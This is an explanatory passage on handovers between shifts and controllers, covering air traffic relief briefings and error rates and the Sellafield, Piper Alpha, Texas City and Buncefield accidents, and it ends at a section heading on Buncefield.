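Some hospitals avoid changing the trainees and the senior doctor on the same day, so that someone on the team still knows the patients. *Analysis of Resident and Attending Physician End-of-Rotation Changeover Days* tested this form of overlap directly, using data on 95,282 patients. Patients in hospital during a change of trainees stayed 0.2 days longer on average, and separating the two changeover days did not alter this. Length of stay is a crude measure, though, and a senior doctor who remained might have prevented errors without shortening patients' stays.

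## Replacing a controller at an air traffic control position

Air traffic controllers replace one another far more often than doctors do. At an en route centre, which handles aircraft between airports, a controller typically sits at a radar screen showing one sector of airspace. The seat and its duties are called a position. Bailey (2012), in *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*, found that controllers began almost 1.4 million spells on position at six American en route centres in 2006, or more than 600 a day per centre. The average spell lasted 55 minutes.

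Aircraft keep moving while controllers change places, so an omission from the briefing may lead within minutes to an operational error, in which a controller lets aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. En route aircraft must usually be at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Most errors are small. In Bailey's analysis of 1,293 errors from 2001 to 2003, the aircraft kept at least three-quarters of the required separation in 81% of cases and less than about a third in 1%.

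The count of air traffic control errors is unusually complete. *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature* (Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues, 2006) reports that software at en route centres has alerted managers when aircraft lose separation since the 1980s. Hospital researchers mostly depend on someone noticing an error and reporting it.

### The relief procedure

The FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) divides the handover into four steps, on the grounds that controllers often forget or only partly cover important information, especially when they rely on memory.

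| Step | Incoming controller | Outgoing controller |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | Follows a checklist, reads the displays that show the status of equipment and procedures, watches the traffic, listens to the radio, then says she is ready | Continues to control the traffic |
| Verbal briefing | Asks whatever she needs to understand the situation | Explains anything abnormal or of special interest, describes the traffic and says which aircraft are in radio contact, then answers every question |
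| Assumption of responsibility | Says that she has taken over | Releases the position and notes the time |
| Review | Checks and updates what she has learned, and checks the equipment | Goes through the checklist and notes again, points out anything he missed, watches whether she needs help, then signs her on and himself off |

The preview comes before the briefing because talking adds to the work of the outgoing controller, who is still separating aircraft. The incoming controller first learns as much as she can by reading and watching. The two can then use the briefing to cover what the screen doesn't make obvious, such as an aircraft that has permission to take off but is not yet in the air, or an agreement with a neighbouring sector. After an error, investigators listen to the recording of the briefing.

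During the review, the outgoing controller stays to watch the new one, generally for less than 30 seconds (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008, *En Route Operational Errors*). That is enough time to notice that the new controller is overwhelmed, but not that she has misunderstood a plan for an aircraft that needs to turn in ten minutes.

Responsibility for the traffic passes the moment the incoming controller says that she has it. Both controllers are equally responsible for the briefing, as flight service specialists are. Under FAA rules, the outgoing controller must give a complete and accurate briefing, and the incoming controller must make sure that a briefing takes place and that she is fully satisfied with it. But she can't ask about something she has no reason to suspect, so the rule works only if the preview has given her some independent knowledge of the traffic.

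The FAA also tells controllers not to rush and to write down changes as they happen rather than remember them at the end. It advises extra care when more than one person takes over or leaves at the same time. If a sector's radar controller and assistant leave together, nobody who knows the traffic remains.

### Errors soon after a change

Researchers have noticed for decades that controllers make many of their errors soon after taking over a position. In *The Role of Shiftwork and Fatigue in Air Traffic Control Operational Errors*, Delia Rocco (1999) examined 3,222 error reports from 1988 to 1994, from en route centres and the radar facilities that handle aircraft near airports. The number of errors fell the longer controllers had been on position, although she had expected it to rise as they tired. In 46% of the reports the controller had been on position for 30 minutes or less, and in 47%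 the controller's last activity before taking the position had been a break.

Lowry and colleagues (2005), as summarised by Bailey and colleagues, found that about 15% to 18% of all errors occurred in each of the first three ten-minute intervals after a controller took over a position. The pattern was similar at en route centres, airport towers and the radar facilities near airports. Lowry and colleagues suggested that either the briefings were inadequate or controllers had taken over during busy periods.

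The FAA repeatedly tried to reduce early errors by improving the briefing, but they remained as common as before. It is hard to tell whether any of these efforts helped. Schroeder and colleagues collected 222 initiatives of all kinds to reduce operational errors between 1986 and 2005, and found little evidence for claims that some had succeeded.

Delia Rocco reports that investigators listed the briefing as a cause in only 5.1% of errors. If poor briefings caused the early peak, the figure should have been much higher, unless investigators missed most of the cases.

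### Why early minutes collect more errors

The early peak in errors could also arise if handovers did no harm. Every spell on position has a first ten minutes, but only the longer ones continue past 40 or 50 minutes. Controllers therefore spend more total time in the early minutes than in later ones, and will make more errors then even if the risk per minute never changes.

Suppose controllers begin 10,000 spells on position. Of these, 4,000 last ten minutes, 3,000 last 20 minutes and 3,000 last 30 minutes. In every ten-minute interval, one controller in 1,000 makes an error.

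| Minutes on position | Controllers on position | Errors | Errors per 1,000 controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 10,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 to 20 | 6,000 | 6 | 1 |
| 20 to 30 | 3,000 | 3 | 1 |

More than half of the 19 errors happened in the first ten minutes, although controllers were no more likely to make a mistake then than later. The timing of the errors alone therefore does not show that the briefing was at fault.

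To correct for this, researchers need to know how long controllers stayed on position when nothing went wrong. Lowry and colleagues and Bailey and colleagues recognised the problem but could not get the data because agreements between the FAA and its staff prevented their release. Bailey later obtained the 2006 sign-on and sign-off times from the Chicago, Washington, Indianapolis, New York, Cleveland and Atlanta centres. He matched them with the centres' 290 operational errors and calculated what he called a time-on-position probability index.

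For each ten-minute interval *m*, the index is the number of errors divided by the number of controllers still on position when the interval began:

*P*ₘ = *E*ₘ / (*S*ₘ + *S*ₘ₊₁ + … + *S*₁₃)

Here *E*ₘ is the number of errors in the interval, and *S* is the number of controllers who signed off in that interval or in each later one. The thirteenth interval covers everything beyond two hours. More controllers signed off between 40 and 50 minutes than in any other interval, so comparing errors with sign-offs would make the early peak look real. But someone who signs off after 45 minutes was also at risk in the first ten, so the denominator includes later sign-offs.

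| Minutes on position | Controllers on position at the start | Errors | Errors per 100,000 controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 1,397,206 | 52 | 3.7 |
| 10 to 20 | 1,263,945 | 43 | 3.4 |
| 20 to 30 | 1,158,270 | 50 | 4.3 |
| 30 to 40 | 1,035,214 | 36 | 3.5 |
| 40 to 50 | 874,583 | 25 | 2.9 |
| 50 to 60 | 681,312 | 24 | 3.5 |
| 60 to 70 | 510,628 | 26 | 5.1 |
| 70 to 80 | 372,515 | 15 | 4.0 |
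| 80 to 90 | 257,452 | 6 | 2.3 |

Only 13 errors happened after 90 minutes, too few to give reliable rates.

The early peak almost disappears when exposure is taken into account. The first 30 minutes had half of the errors, much as in the earlier studies, but also 48% of the exposure. The first ten minutes had 18% of both. The error rate in those ten minutes was 1.02 times the rate in all later intervals combined, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.38. At the upper end of that range, taking over a position would cause about 1.4 extra errors for every 100,000 changes of controller. The risk over a whole spell was about 21 errors per 100,000. Bailey gives a controller's chance of an error each time she signs on as four in 100,000, but that is the average for a single ten-minute interval.

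Bailey tentatively attributes 14 of the first 52 errors to the change of controller, because the index falls from 0.004% in the first interval to 0.003% in the second. Most of that fall comes from rounding. The unrounded figures differ by only 0.3 per 100,000, which would account for four or five errors. He says he can't explain why the index rises again in the third interval.

He suspects that the higher rates after an hour reflect fatigue, and estimates that something specific to the period from 50 to 80 minutes caused 21 of its 65 errors. But the average rate for all spells would produce 57 errors in that period, and chance could easily account for the other eight. A constant error rate fits all 13 intervals well. Among controllers who mostly work for less than 90 minutes at a time, neither lost continuity nor fatigue raises the error rate enough to show up in a year of data from six busy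 centres.

This does not prove that changes of controller are harmless, because the index does not account for traffic. Schroeder and colleagues found that national traffic volume was the best predictor of the number of errors, and Bailey and colleagues found that controllers usually replaced one another when traffic was light. If the first ten minutes are quieter than average, an equal error rate per minute could mean a higher rate per aircraft. Supervisors may also let controllers stay longer on quiet positions, which would make long spells look safer than they are.

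The result weakens Bailey and colleagues' proposal, made before the exposure data were available, to avoid unnecessary changes when the outgoing controller has been on position for ten minutes or less. Almost one spell in ten at the six centres ended within ten minutes. If the risk is constant, keeping those controllers in place would mostly move errors from the first minutes of one person's spell to the later minutes of another's.

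### Errors that investigators blamed on the briefing

A briefing can still cause an error, even if briefings do not explain the early peak. Bailey and colleagues studied 1,965 errors at en route centres between June 2001 and June 2004, using the forms that investigators complete after each error. Investigators had marked the relief briefing as a cause in 455 of them, or 23%. They were also supposed to mark whether nobody used the checklist, the briefing was incomplete, the incoming controller did not use the information given, or something else went wrong, but they did so for only 30 of the 455.

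The researchers therefore asked eight controllers with at least 15 years' experience to read the investigators' written accounts. Only 74 of the 455 accounts mentioned the briefing. Those 74 make up 4% of all the errors, close to the 5.1% in Delia Rocco's earlier data, so the 23% is probably too high. Bailey and colleagues learned that some investigators marked any departure from procedure on the form, whether or not it had contributed to the error. Local managers saw little benefit in filling in the database carefully, and controllers who expected punishment had a reason not to explain what they had been thinking.

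From the forms and the accounts, the researchers identified what went wrong with the briefing in 37 errors. Incomplete briefings made up 38.5% of the faults, unused information 35.9%, and failure to use the checklist 15.4%. About half of the 37 errors happened in the first ten minutes, far more than the share of exposure would predict. Poor briefings probably explain some of this excess, but investigators are also more likely to blame the briefing for an error five minutes after a change than for one 50 minutes after it.

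In the first ten minutes, nine faults were failures by the incoming controller to use information, and five were incomplete briefings. In the next ten minutes, two were failures to use information and four were incomplete briefings. An omission from the briefing may plausibly take longer to cause trouble than an ignored warning, but these numbers are too small to show it.

The experienced controllers also noticed that relief briefings are given for two reasons. In a replacement, one controller takes over from another, usually so the first can take a break. Replacements also occur when a supervisor combines two positions or two sectors under one person. In an assistance transfer, the workload is becoming too heavy, so a second controller takes over some of the duties or part of the airspace while the first keeps the rest.

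Of the 74 errors whose written accounts mentioned a briefing, 61 followed the replacement of a controller and 13 followed an assistance transfer. Twenty-seven of the 61 happened in the first ten minutes on position, compared with two of the 13. Part of the difference may come from how the FAA measures time on position. If a controller gets help after 30 minutes and an error follows at once, the FAA counts the error as happening 30 minutes into that controller's time on position.

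No account of a replacement included outside pressure to hurry, whereas errors after assistance transfers usually followed a delay. Either the overloaded controller asked for help too late, or the supervisor was slow to provide it or insist on it. The two controllers then had to brief each other when they had the least time. Assistance should reduce the loss of continuity because someone who knows the traffic stays in place, but much of that advantage disappears if help arrives only in an emergency. Telling controllers not to rush doesn't help those who have no choice. Bailey and colleagues recommend that briefing procedures cover the two kinds of transfer separately and include what to do when there is little time.

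### Building a picture of the traffic

Bailey and colleagues adapted a model by Kallus, Van Damme and Dittmann (1999) for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, to explain why an incoming controller might hear a good briefing and still make an error. The model describes how an incoming radar controller ideally builds a mental picture of the traffic.

The incoming controller starts building a mental picture of the sector before she reaches the position. She recalls what the sector normally looks like and updates this with the day's information on weather, equipment and procedures. At the position, she studies the radar and flight data and watches her colleague work. She adds the movement of the traffic to her picture and starts to guess what is going on. During the briefing, she corrects these guesses and works out how the outgoing controller plans to manage the traffic.

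The incoming controller then imagines what will happen if the outgoing controller's plan continues, and looks for conflicts between aircraft that he has not mentioned. If she sees none, she turns his plan into one of her own and takes over. If she sees one, she must point it out, and the two decide whether to resolve it before or after the change. If they leave it until after, she needs a solution ready before she accepts the position.

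The model also includes a shortcut, in which an experienced controller may recognise a familiar pattern on the screen and feel ready without working out what her colleague intends. Suppose he has let two aircraft converge at 33,000 feet because he plans to turn one of them in six minutes, once a third has passed. She hears him mention this in the briefing, but she usually handles such traffic by changing altitudes and is already thinking about a busy group of arrivals. She takes over a sector that looks calm and does not turn the aircraft six minutes later.

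This controller has detected both aircraft but has not foreseen what they will do, which is a failure of situation awareness. Bailey and colleagues examined 24 errors with evidence of both a faulty briefing and a loss of situation awareness. The controller did not foresee what the aircraft would do in 18 of them, did not understand the information displayed in 14, and did not detect it in 12. Some errors involved more than one of these failures. In one case, a controller took over from a colleague, was told what she needed to know, and made an error 11 minutes later because she had not worked out where the aircraft were heading.

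These cases fit the model but do not test it, because the investigators did not record what the controllers had been thinking. A controller may have taken the shortcut, forgotten what she had heard, or never thought about it. About 70% of errors in the study involved a loss of situation awareness, including many unrelated to a briefing. Bailey and colleagues present the model as an idealised aid to thinking.

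They criticize the checklist because of this gap between what controllers say and what they understand. They consider a complete verbal briefing necessary but insufficient. Investigators can hear on the recording whether the outgoing controller covered every item, but not whether the incoming controller had an accurate picture when she accepted the position. The length of the briefing doesn't reliably show this either, because some controllers process information faster than others and some traffic is simple. So a facility could comply perfectly with the checklist and still have controllers taking over before they are ready.

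Bailey and colleagues want controllers to practise changes of position in a simulator, where they can see that taking over unprepared reduces the margin of safety. They also propose observing ordinary shifts, as airlines do with their crews. Nobody knows how often controllers make the same mistakes without any aircraft coming too close together.

A simpler check would be to have the incoming controller read back the plan. The FAA's steps require her to ask questions, but not to say what she expects to happen next. If she had to describe the next ten minutes of traffic before taking over, the outgoing controller would hear whether she intended to turn the aircraft. In NASA's bolt experiment, people who were free to check each other's understanding seldom did, which suggests that controllers would need a rule requiring the read-back. The extra half-minute of talk would add to the outgoing controller's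 workload, so the rule would suit an ordinary replacement better than a rushed request for help.

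## Sellafield 1983 and Piper Alpha 1988: what the written record left out

If an air traffic controller forgets to mention a converging aircraft, the mistake may show on the screen within minutes. In a process plant, a tank can hold the wrong liquid or a pipe can lack a valve for hours or days before it matters. The control room instruments may show nothing unusual in that time, so each shift depends on what earlier shifts wrote down or said. According to HSE, most accidents caused by poor communication at shift handover have involved planned maintenance, which often changes a plant in ways that only the people doing the work can see. The Sellafield discharge and the Piper Alpha disaster both followed planned maintenance.

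### The sea tank at Sellafield

British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) reprocessed used nuclear fuel at Sellafield, on the coast of north-west England, and was allowed to pump limited amounts of radioactivity out to sea. In November 1983 it washed out the reprocessing plant during annual maintenance, and abnormal discharges followed from 11 to 16 November. The environment secretary told Parliament that a "management error" had sent unusually radioactive liquid, solvent and solid particles to a sea tank, which held waste before BNFL pumped it out (Hansard, 1983). Staff tried to move the more radioactive material to another tank, but the same statement to the House of Lords describes this as only partially successful, and a significant quantity reached the sea (Hansard, 1983).

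HSE, which published a review of research on shift handover in 1996, attributes the discharge to a failure of communication between shifts. Tanks are prone to this kind of failure because people who did not fill them have to rely on someone else's description of the contents. In an invented example, the first shift logs "wash-out liquor with solvent, hold for sampling", the second writes "wash-out liquor, hold", and the third writes "wash-out liquor in sea tank". All three entries are true, but the last omits both the solvent and the instruction to hold, so the fourth shift may pump the tank out. HSE's one-sentence account does not quote the log entries or give the number of shifts involved, so it does not show that the description changed in this way.

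It is not certain that a handover was to blame for the 1983 Sellafield discharge. Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer and former safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, writes in Nuclear Engineering International that both official reports blamed an operating error, but that it is not entirely clear whether the error came from poor communication between shifts, poor training or wrong judgement.

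Kletz thinks that both reports missed a more important cause, the pipework. BNFL believed that if the wrong liquid reached a sea tank, staff could pump it back to the plant. But the return line was two inches in diameter, and part of the route back ran through the ten-inch sea line. The sea line had 25 times the cross-section, so the same flow moved through it 25 times more slowly. The solids settled there, and later discharges washed them out to sea. Kletz argues that a hazard and operability study, in which a team works through a design asking what would happen if each flow went wrong, would have found the problem.

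Engineers could therefore have made the communication error much less harmful. BNFL's first repairs took this approach by adding automatic cut-offs, which work even when the log is wrong. According to Hansard (1984), the company began installing these cut-offs for the pumps and monitors on the discharge line, and the inspectors judged that a similar discharge could no longer happen. Jack Cunningham, the local MP, told the House that this part of the plant had lacked warning systems.

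Like the air traffic controllers who expected punishment, staff at Sellafield may have had reasons not to explain what went wrong. When the two reports came out in February 1984, the Director of Public Prosecutions was still looking into the incident. Kletz gives an example of how severe the blame can be. In 1976 an air traffic controller in Yugoslavia went to look for his relief, who was late, and left an overworked assistant alone for eight minutes. The assistant made a slip, two aircraft collided and 176 people died. A court sentenced the assistant to seven years in prison, but the authorities released him after two years, following protests.

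The Sellafield discharge did far less harm. The environment secretary said that nobody risked death, and that the danger was skin irritation from prolonged contact with contaminated material on the beaches. Three months later, the government was still advising people not to use the beaches unnecessarily.

Other plants have had similar failures on a smaller scale. Brazier (1996), in *Sources of Data For Use in Human Factors Studies*, summarises a company report on a release of untreated effluent into a drain. Operators had started a process without knowing that the effluent control was set to manual, because the previous shift's operator had neither logged this nor mentioned it. After a similar earlier incident, someone had proposed fitting interlocks, devices that block an unsafe action, but the company fitted them only after the second incident, when it also began auditing its log books.

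### Permits to work

Process plants also record maintenance on permits to work, which are signed forms that each allow particular people to do one job on one piece of equipment. Before a maintenance team overhauls a pump, for example, the plant's operators close the valves on either side of it, drain it and cut off its power. They write these precautions on the permit, and the team's supervisor signs it. Nobody may start the pump while the permit is open. When the team finishes, the supervisor signs again, and the operators inspect the work and cancel the permit before restoring the power. If the shift ends before the job is finished, the operators can suspend the permit, and the pump stays out of use until the team returns.

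A permit system adds handovers of its own, because the operators hand equipment to the maintenance team and later take it back. Both groups may change shift while the work is unfinished. HSE's advice on handover covers handovers between departments as well as between shifts. The system protects people only if whoever is about to start the pump knows about every open or suspended permit that affects it.

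### Piper Alpha on 6 July 1988

Piper Alpha was an oil platform 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. According to Lloyd's Market Association's *Piper Alpha* (2020), production began in 1976, and a later requirement to export gas meant extensive changes to the original design. Processing gas produces condensate, a flammable liquid that on Piper Alpha was mainly propane.

Two pumps, A and B, injected the condensate into the pipeline that carried oil to shore, one running while the other stood by. Without them, the platform and two others connected to it would have had to shut down, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*. Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *Piper Alpha Lessons for Life Cycle Safety Management*, reports that a small leak appeared at one of pump B's pressure switches on 4 July, and that staff replaced the switch the next day.

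On the morning of 6 July, a maintenance team disconnected pump A from its pipes and power supply for routine work. Staff also removed the pump's pressure relief valve for inspection and closed the open pipe ends with solid metal plates called blind flanges. The valve, which releases fluid if the pressure gets too high, was normally fitted in the module above, out of sight of the pump. Staff planned to refit it on the same shift but had not done so by six in the evening.

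The Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Process Safety* reports that the night shift knew about two of the three maintenance jobs on pump A but not about the work on the valve. Plocher and colleagues, citing the public inquiry, add that the outgoing and incoming staff discussed the pump at the handover but did not mention the valve. Nobody had recorded the valve's removal in the control room log or the maintenance log. According to Lloyd's Market Association, staff had left the permit for the valve work in the main control room.

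moonmetrix, a personal blog that carries less weight than the inquiry report, explains how a permit could sit there unread. Under the procedures of Occidental, the company that ran the platform, maintenance staff and operators were supposed to inspect the work together and sign the permit together. But maintenance staff finished work just as the operators were busy with their own handovers. They got into the habit of signing the permit and leaving it in the control room or the safety office. The lead operators did not go through suspended permits when they changed shift.

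| Where the night shift might have learned about the valve | What they would have found |
|---|---|
| Control room and maintenance logs | No entry about the valve |
| Conversation with the outgoing staff | An account of the pump work that left out the valve |
| The permit for the valve work | The information they needed, if they had known to look for it |
| The pump itself | No visible sign, because the open pipe was in the module above |

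Late that evening pump B stopped and would not restart. Marsh (2023), in *Gas Condensate Reinjection Pump Leak*, explains that liquid was building up in the equipment that separated it from the gas, which would eventually have shut down the whole platform. The operators knew that pump A was out of service for maintenance but not that part of its pipework was missing, so restarting pump A must have looked like a reasonable way to keep the platform running. At about ten o'clock, condensate exploded in the gas compression module.

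### How certain the inquiry was

The public inquiry, led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen, heard evidence for 180 days. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* reports that little physical evidence remained and none of the platform's senior managers had survived. The inquiry could conclusively rule out few of the many explanations suggested, although many were extremely improbable. It concluded that the most likely cause was a leak of condensate, perhaps as little as 30 kg in 30 seconds, through an improperly secured blind flange.

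According to BTW Media, the inquiry's standard of proof was the balance of probabilities, meaning that it judged this explanation more likely than not. AIChE's *Piper Alpha case history* adds that investigators relied on eyewitness accounts. Some reports sound more certain, such as Oil & Gas Journal (1990), which wrote that the inquiry had confirmed a condensate leak in the gas compression module as the cause. A leak in this module would not necessarily have come from the flange.

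If the condensate did escape from somewhere else, the night shift still took over without knowing about the valve, but their ignorance may not have caused the explosion. The inquiry's explanation is still the best available and fits the sequence of events closely.

Hansard (1990) records that 167 men died in the Piper Alpha disaster. According to BTW Media, 165 of the 226 people on the platform died and 61 survived, and two rescuers from a standby vessel also died. Plocher and colleagues give a total of 165, probably because they did not count the rescuers.

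### Causes other than the handover

The night shift's ignorance of the missing valve can explain why they started the pump, but not why the explosion killed so many people. A tightly fitted flange might have held. The explosion cut off the main power and disabled the control room, and the firefighting water supply failed soon afterwards, as Oil & Gas Journal reported. Larger explosions followed. The Society of Petroleum Engineers attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the three high-pressure pipelines connected to the platform, which held a great deal of gas. All three eventually ruptured. Loss Prevention Bulletin estimates that the flames were about 200 metres high and that the fires released energy three times as fast as the whole United Kingdom was using it.

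Most of the men who died on Piper Alpha were in the living quarters. The inquiry found that nobody had systematically tried to lead them out, and that fewer might have died if they had left. Most of the survivors climbed down knotted ropes or jumped into the sea. Lord Cullen also criticised Occidental's managers for their superficial attitude to the risk of a major accident.

The permit practice was partly a handover problem and partly one of these wider failures. If maintenance staff and operators had inspected the pump together at six o'clock, as Occidental's procedure required, the operators would have learned that the valve was missing before they briefed the night shift. The written procedure was sound on this point, but managers had allowed maintenance staff to return permits during the operators' shift change, when neither group had time for the other.

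### What Lord Cullen's inquiry changed

Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. Energy Voice calls the transfer of responsibility for offshore safety to HSE perhaps the most important. Brazier writes that the inquiry was particularly critical of handover procedures in the North Sea and that most companies had made major improvements by 1996.

Brazier studied one North Sea platform in detail after these changes. Almost everyone on it had to keep a log or write a report at the end of each shift and each tour of duty. Permit controllers kept a list of all permits and sent the managers a daily report on the current ones. The operations supervisor reviewed every active permit before handing over to the next tour. Many companies also distinguished a logbook, which records what has happened, from a handover report, which describes the current state of the plant and the work still under way.

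At the refinery where Adamson and colleagues watched handovers, most log books were ruled desk diaries with no set headings. Operators wrote mainly about what had already happened and said little about what should or might happen next. The refinery then introduced compulsory headings, including safety, maintenance problems and unfinished work. On Piper Alpha, an operator who had to write something under "unfinished work" might have asked about the valve.

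The simulator experiment at the Durban refinery gives some idea of how much headings help. Plocher and colleagues compared operators' logs with a model log written by experienced engineers. Outgoing operators recorded 76% of the expected items with the checklist logbook, compared with 57% with the ordinary one. The checklist required them to state when they had nothing to report under a heading, so a blank could not be taken to mean that all was well. Some of the improvement may again be due to practice, and about a quarter of the items were missing even with the checklist.

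### What a better handover could have prevented

If the inquiry was right about the flange, the night shift would probably have avoided the explosion had they known about the valve. They would have had to let the platform shut down, and Occidental would have lost production. The men on board would still have been living beside three large gas pipelines, with poor arrangements for evacuation, and another leak could have killed many of them.

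It is less obvious which change to the handover would have given the night shift this information. Read-back would probably not have helped, because it exposes misunderstandings of what someone said but seldom exposes what nobody mentioned. An outgoing operator who forgot the valve, or never knew it was still missing, would have heard the incoming operator repeat an account of the two other jobs and confirmed it.

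If the maintenance staff had left the permit without speaking to anyone, a longer conversation between the operators would have failed for the same reason. It would have been more useful for the operators to read through all open and suspended permits together, grouped by equipment. Anyone looking up pump A would then have seen three jobs instead of two. People who approve an AI system's actions would need a similar list wherever an approval given on one shift can still take effect on the next.

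Managers could also have had the maintenance team stop work half an hour before the operators' shift change, so that the two groups could inspect the pump together. HSE recommends planning maintenance to finish within one shift where possible, which removes the need for some handovers. The valve work was already planned that way, but it overran, and the night shift needed a way to learn that it was unfinished.

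A physical barrier would have depended less on memory or paperwork. The maintenance supervisor could have padlocked pump A's power supply and kept the key until the valve was back in place. To start the pump, the operators would have had to find him, and he would presumably have told them about the valve. The automatic cut-offs at Sellafield were a similar safeguard because they did not depend on one shift knowing what another had done.

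More paperwork does not guarantee that important information gets recorded. Brazier collected all the handover paperwork that staff on the North Sea platform wrote in one week. It weighed three and a half kilograms, and much of it was duplication. It described ten human errors. In one, staff could not restart a gas turbine after a total power failure until they discovered that a bypass valve was fully closed. Brazier could not tell from the records whether someone had closed the valve during earlier tests or the operators should have opened it during start-up.

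## Texas City and Buncefield 2005: vessels overfilled across a shift change

In two accidents in 2005, the people on duty did not know how much liquid was in a vessel or which pipe was filling it. In March a distillation tower overflowed at BP's refinery in Texas City, and in December a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London. Both times a faulty gauge hid the rising level, and poor handovers had left the incoming shift with too little information to notice the problem.

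### The night shift at Texas City

The fullest account of the Texas City accident is the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). The board held 370 interviews and studied computer records from five years of earlier startups.

The 170-foot tower separated raffinate, a flammable mixture of hydrocarbons, into light and heavy parts. Operators were restarting it after maintenance. A board operator normally ran it and two other process units from screens in a central control room. On the night of 22 March, a lead operator filled the tower from a smaller control room near the equipment, while the night board operator ran the other two units.

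The startup procedure required a level of 50% on the tower's gauge, which covered only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet. The lead operator filled the tower until the gauge showed 99%. Operators often did this because the level tended to drop during a startup, and running out of liquid could damage the furnace that heated it. The CSB calculated that the tower then held 13 feet of liquid, four feet more than the gauge could measure. One high-level alarm sounded at 3.09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion. A second, independent alarm should have sounded at about eight feet, but it did not, and nobody noticed the failure.

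The crew then stopped the pumps and left the valve at the bottom of the tower closed, so that the day shift could continue the startup. The written procedure assumed it would be continuous and gave no instructions for stopping partway. The lead operator had not ticked off the steps he had completed, so the day shift could not tell from the procedure how far he had got.

### Who met whom in the morning

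The lead operator left shortly before five, about an hour before his shift ended. He told his supervisor and the night board operator that he was going and briefly described what he had done. The central control room's logbook entry was "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." ISOM was the process unit, and "pack" is refinery jargon for "fill." Elsewhere in its report, the CSB gives the entry as "ISOM: Packed raff with raff." Neither version includes the level, the equipment filled or the valve's position.

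The day board operator arrived soon after six and spoke to the night board operator, who had not filled the tower and could add little to the log. This was a double handover, like the ones that worried Arora and colleagues in hospitals. The day operator concluded that the night shift had put liquid only in the tower, but the lead operator had also filled the heat exchangers, pipes and other connected equipment.

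The supervisors did not correct this. The one who knew the unit came in at about 7.15, more than an hour late, and spoke to nobody from the night shift. Managers at an early meeting had understood that the startup would not go ahead, because the raffinate storage tanks seemed to be full. A second supervisor, who had no experience of the unit, heard this at the meeting, but nobody told the operators. The first supervisor told them the startup would go ahead. He left at 10.47 because of a family emergency, and nobody with experience of the unit replaced him.

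Another misunderstanding arose within the day shift. The day lead operator told the board operator by phone and radio where to send the products. He believed he had said not to send light raffinate to its usual tanks. The board operator understood that he should not send out heavy raffinate, which leaves from the bottom of the tower, so he kept the bottom valve shut. Nobody wrote the instruction down. Read-back might well have caught the mistake.

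### Instruments that fitted the wrong picture

Operators resumed pumping raffinate into the tower at 9.51, and no heavy raffinate left it until 12.59. The CSB later calculated the true liquid level at several points.

| Time | Level on the gauge | True level |
|---|---|---|
| Early morning, after the night shift's filling | 99% (about 9 feet) | 13 feet |
| 11.16 a.m. | 93% (8.7 feet) | 67 feet |
| 11.50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
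| 12.42 p.m. | 80% (8 feet) | 140 feet |
| 1.04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

The gauge could not show a level above nine feet, but it kept giving plausible readings, which fell as the tower filled. CSB found that it was miscalibrated. The investigators also calculated how a submerged gauge's reading varies with the density of the surrounding liquid, so the readings probably fell because the liquid became less dense as it warmed.

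The falling level reading made sense to the day board operator. He knew from experience that the level dropped when the pumps filled the connected equipment, and he did not know that this equipment was already full. A fuller handover would have given him less reason to expect a drop, although he also expected the level to fall as the tower heated up. The handover probably contributed to the accident mainly by leaving out this information. The liquid left by the night shift mattered less, because the day shift pumped in far more.

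Other instruments reinforced his mistake. The second alarm had still not sounded, and he took this as confirmation that the level had dropped. Nobody could check the level by eye because the sight glass, a window into the tower, had been too dirty to use for years. A faulty flow meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower when probably nothing was. Anyone who compared that figure with the 20,000 barrels a day going in could have seen that the tower was filling, but the two figures were on separate pages of the control system.

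At 1.14 p.m. liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight forced open three relief valves. Almost 52,000 gallons ran into an old drum whose stack was open to the air, and some spouted from the top of the stack. An idling truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosions and fires injured 180 people and killed 15 others, all contract workers in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

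### No rule about handover, and tired operators

BP had no requirement at Texas City for what operators should communicate at a shift handover. One of its training documents recommended an overlap between supervisors during startups, but managers did not enforce this. About ten years earlier, BP had dealt with the same problem at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, where Adamson and colleagues studied handovers, by introducing logbooks with compulsory headings. CSB compared the Texas City logbooks with those Grangemouth had used before the change and found the same faults.

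The operators were also short of sleep. The day board operator had worked twelve-hour shifts on 29 consecutive days and slept five to six hours a night. CSB estimated that he had lost 43.5 hours of sleep in that time. The night lead operator had worked 33 days in a row. CSB concluded that fatigue probably contributed to the accident, but it could only infer this from the men's schedules. A rested operator who saw the same readings and believed the pipes were empty might have made the same mistake.

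BP's operators worked twelve-hour shifts and came back every day. This rota needed only two handovers a day and should have helped operators keep track of the plant, though it also increased fatigue. It did not prevent a serious loss of information at the handover before the accident.

### Tank 912 at Buncefield

HSE and the Environment Agency jointly regulate major-hazard sites in England and Wales as the Competent Authority. Their report, *Buncefield*, gives details about the causes of the Buncefield accident that they could not publish until the criminal trials were over.

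Fuel reached the depot through three pipelines. The control room supervisors ran one of them, the Finaline. Staff elsewhere controlled the other two, UKOP North and UKOP South, and the supervisors could not directly see whether these were running or how fast.

At 6.50 p.m. on Saturday 10 December, unleaded petrol began flowing from UKOP South into Tank 912, which could hold six million litres. A large batch of unleaded was also arriving through the Finaline. At 3.05 a.m. the gauge on Tank 912 stuck, and the reading on the screen stayed the same while the petrol kept rising. The gauge's three alarms all depended on that reading. The supervisors usually waited for an alarm before acting, so nothing prompted them to look at the tank.

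Petrol began to spill from the roof vents at 5.37. A cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across and exploded just after six, probably when the firefighting water pump started. By then more than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people and the fire burned for five days, but nobody died. The neighbouring industrial estate was fairly quiet because it was early on a Sunday.

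### What the supervisors believed

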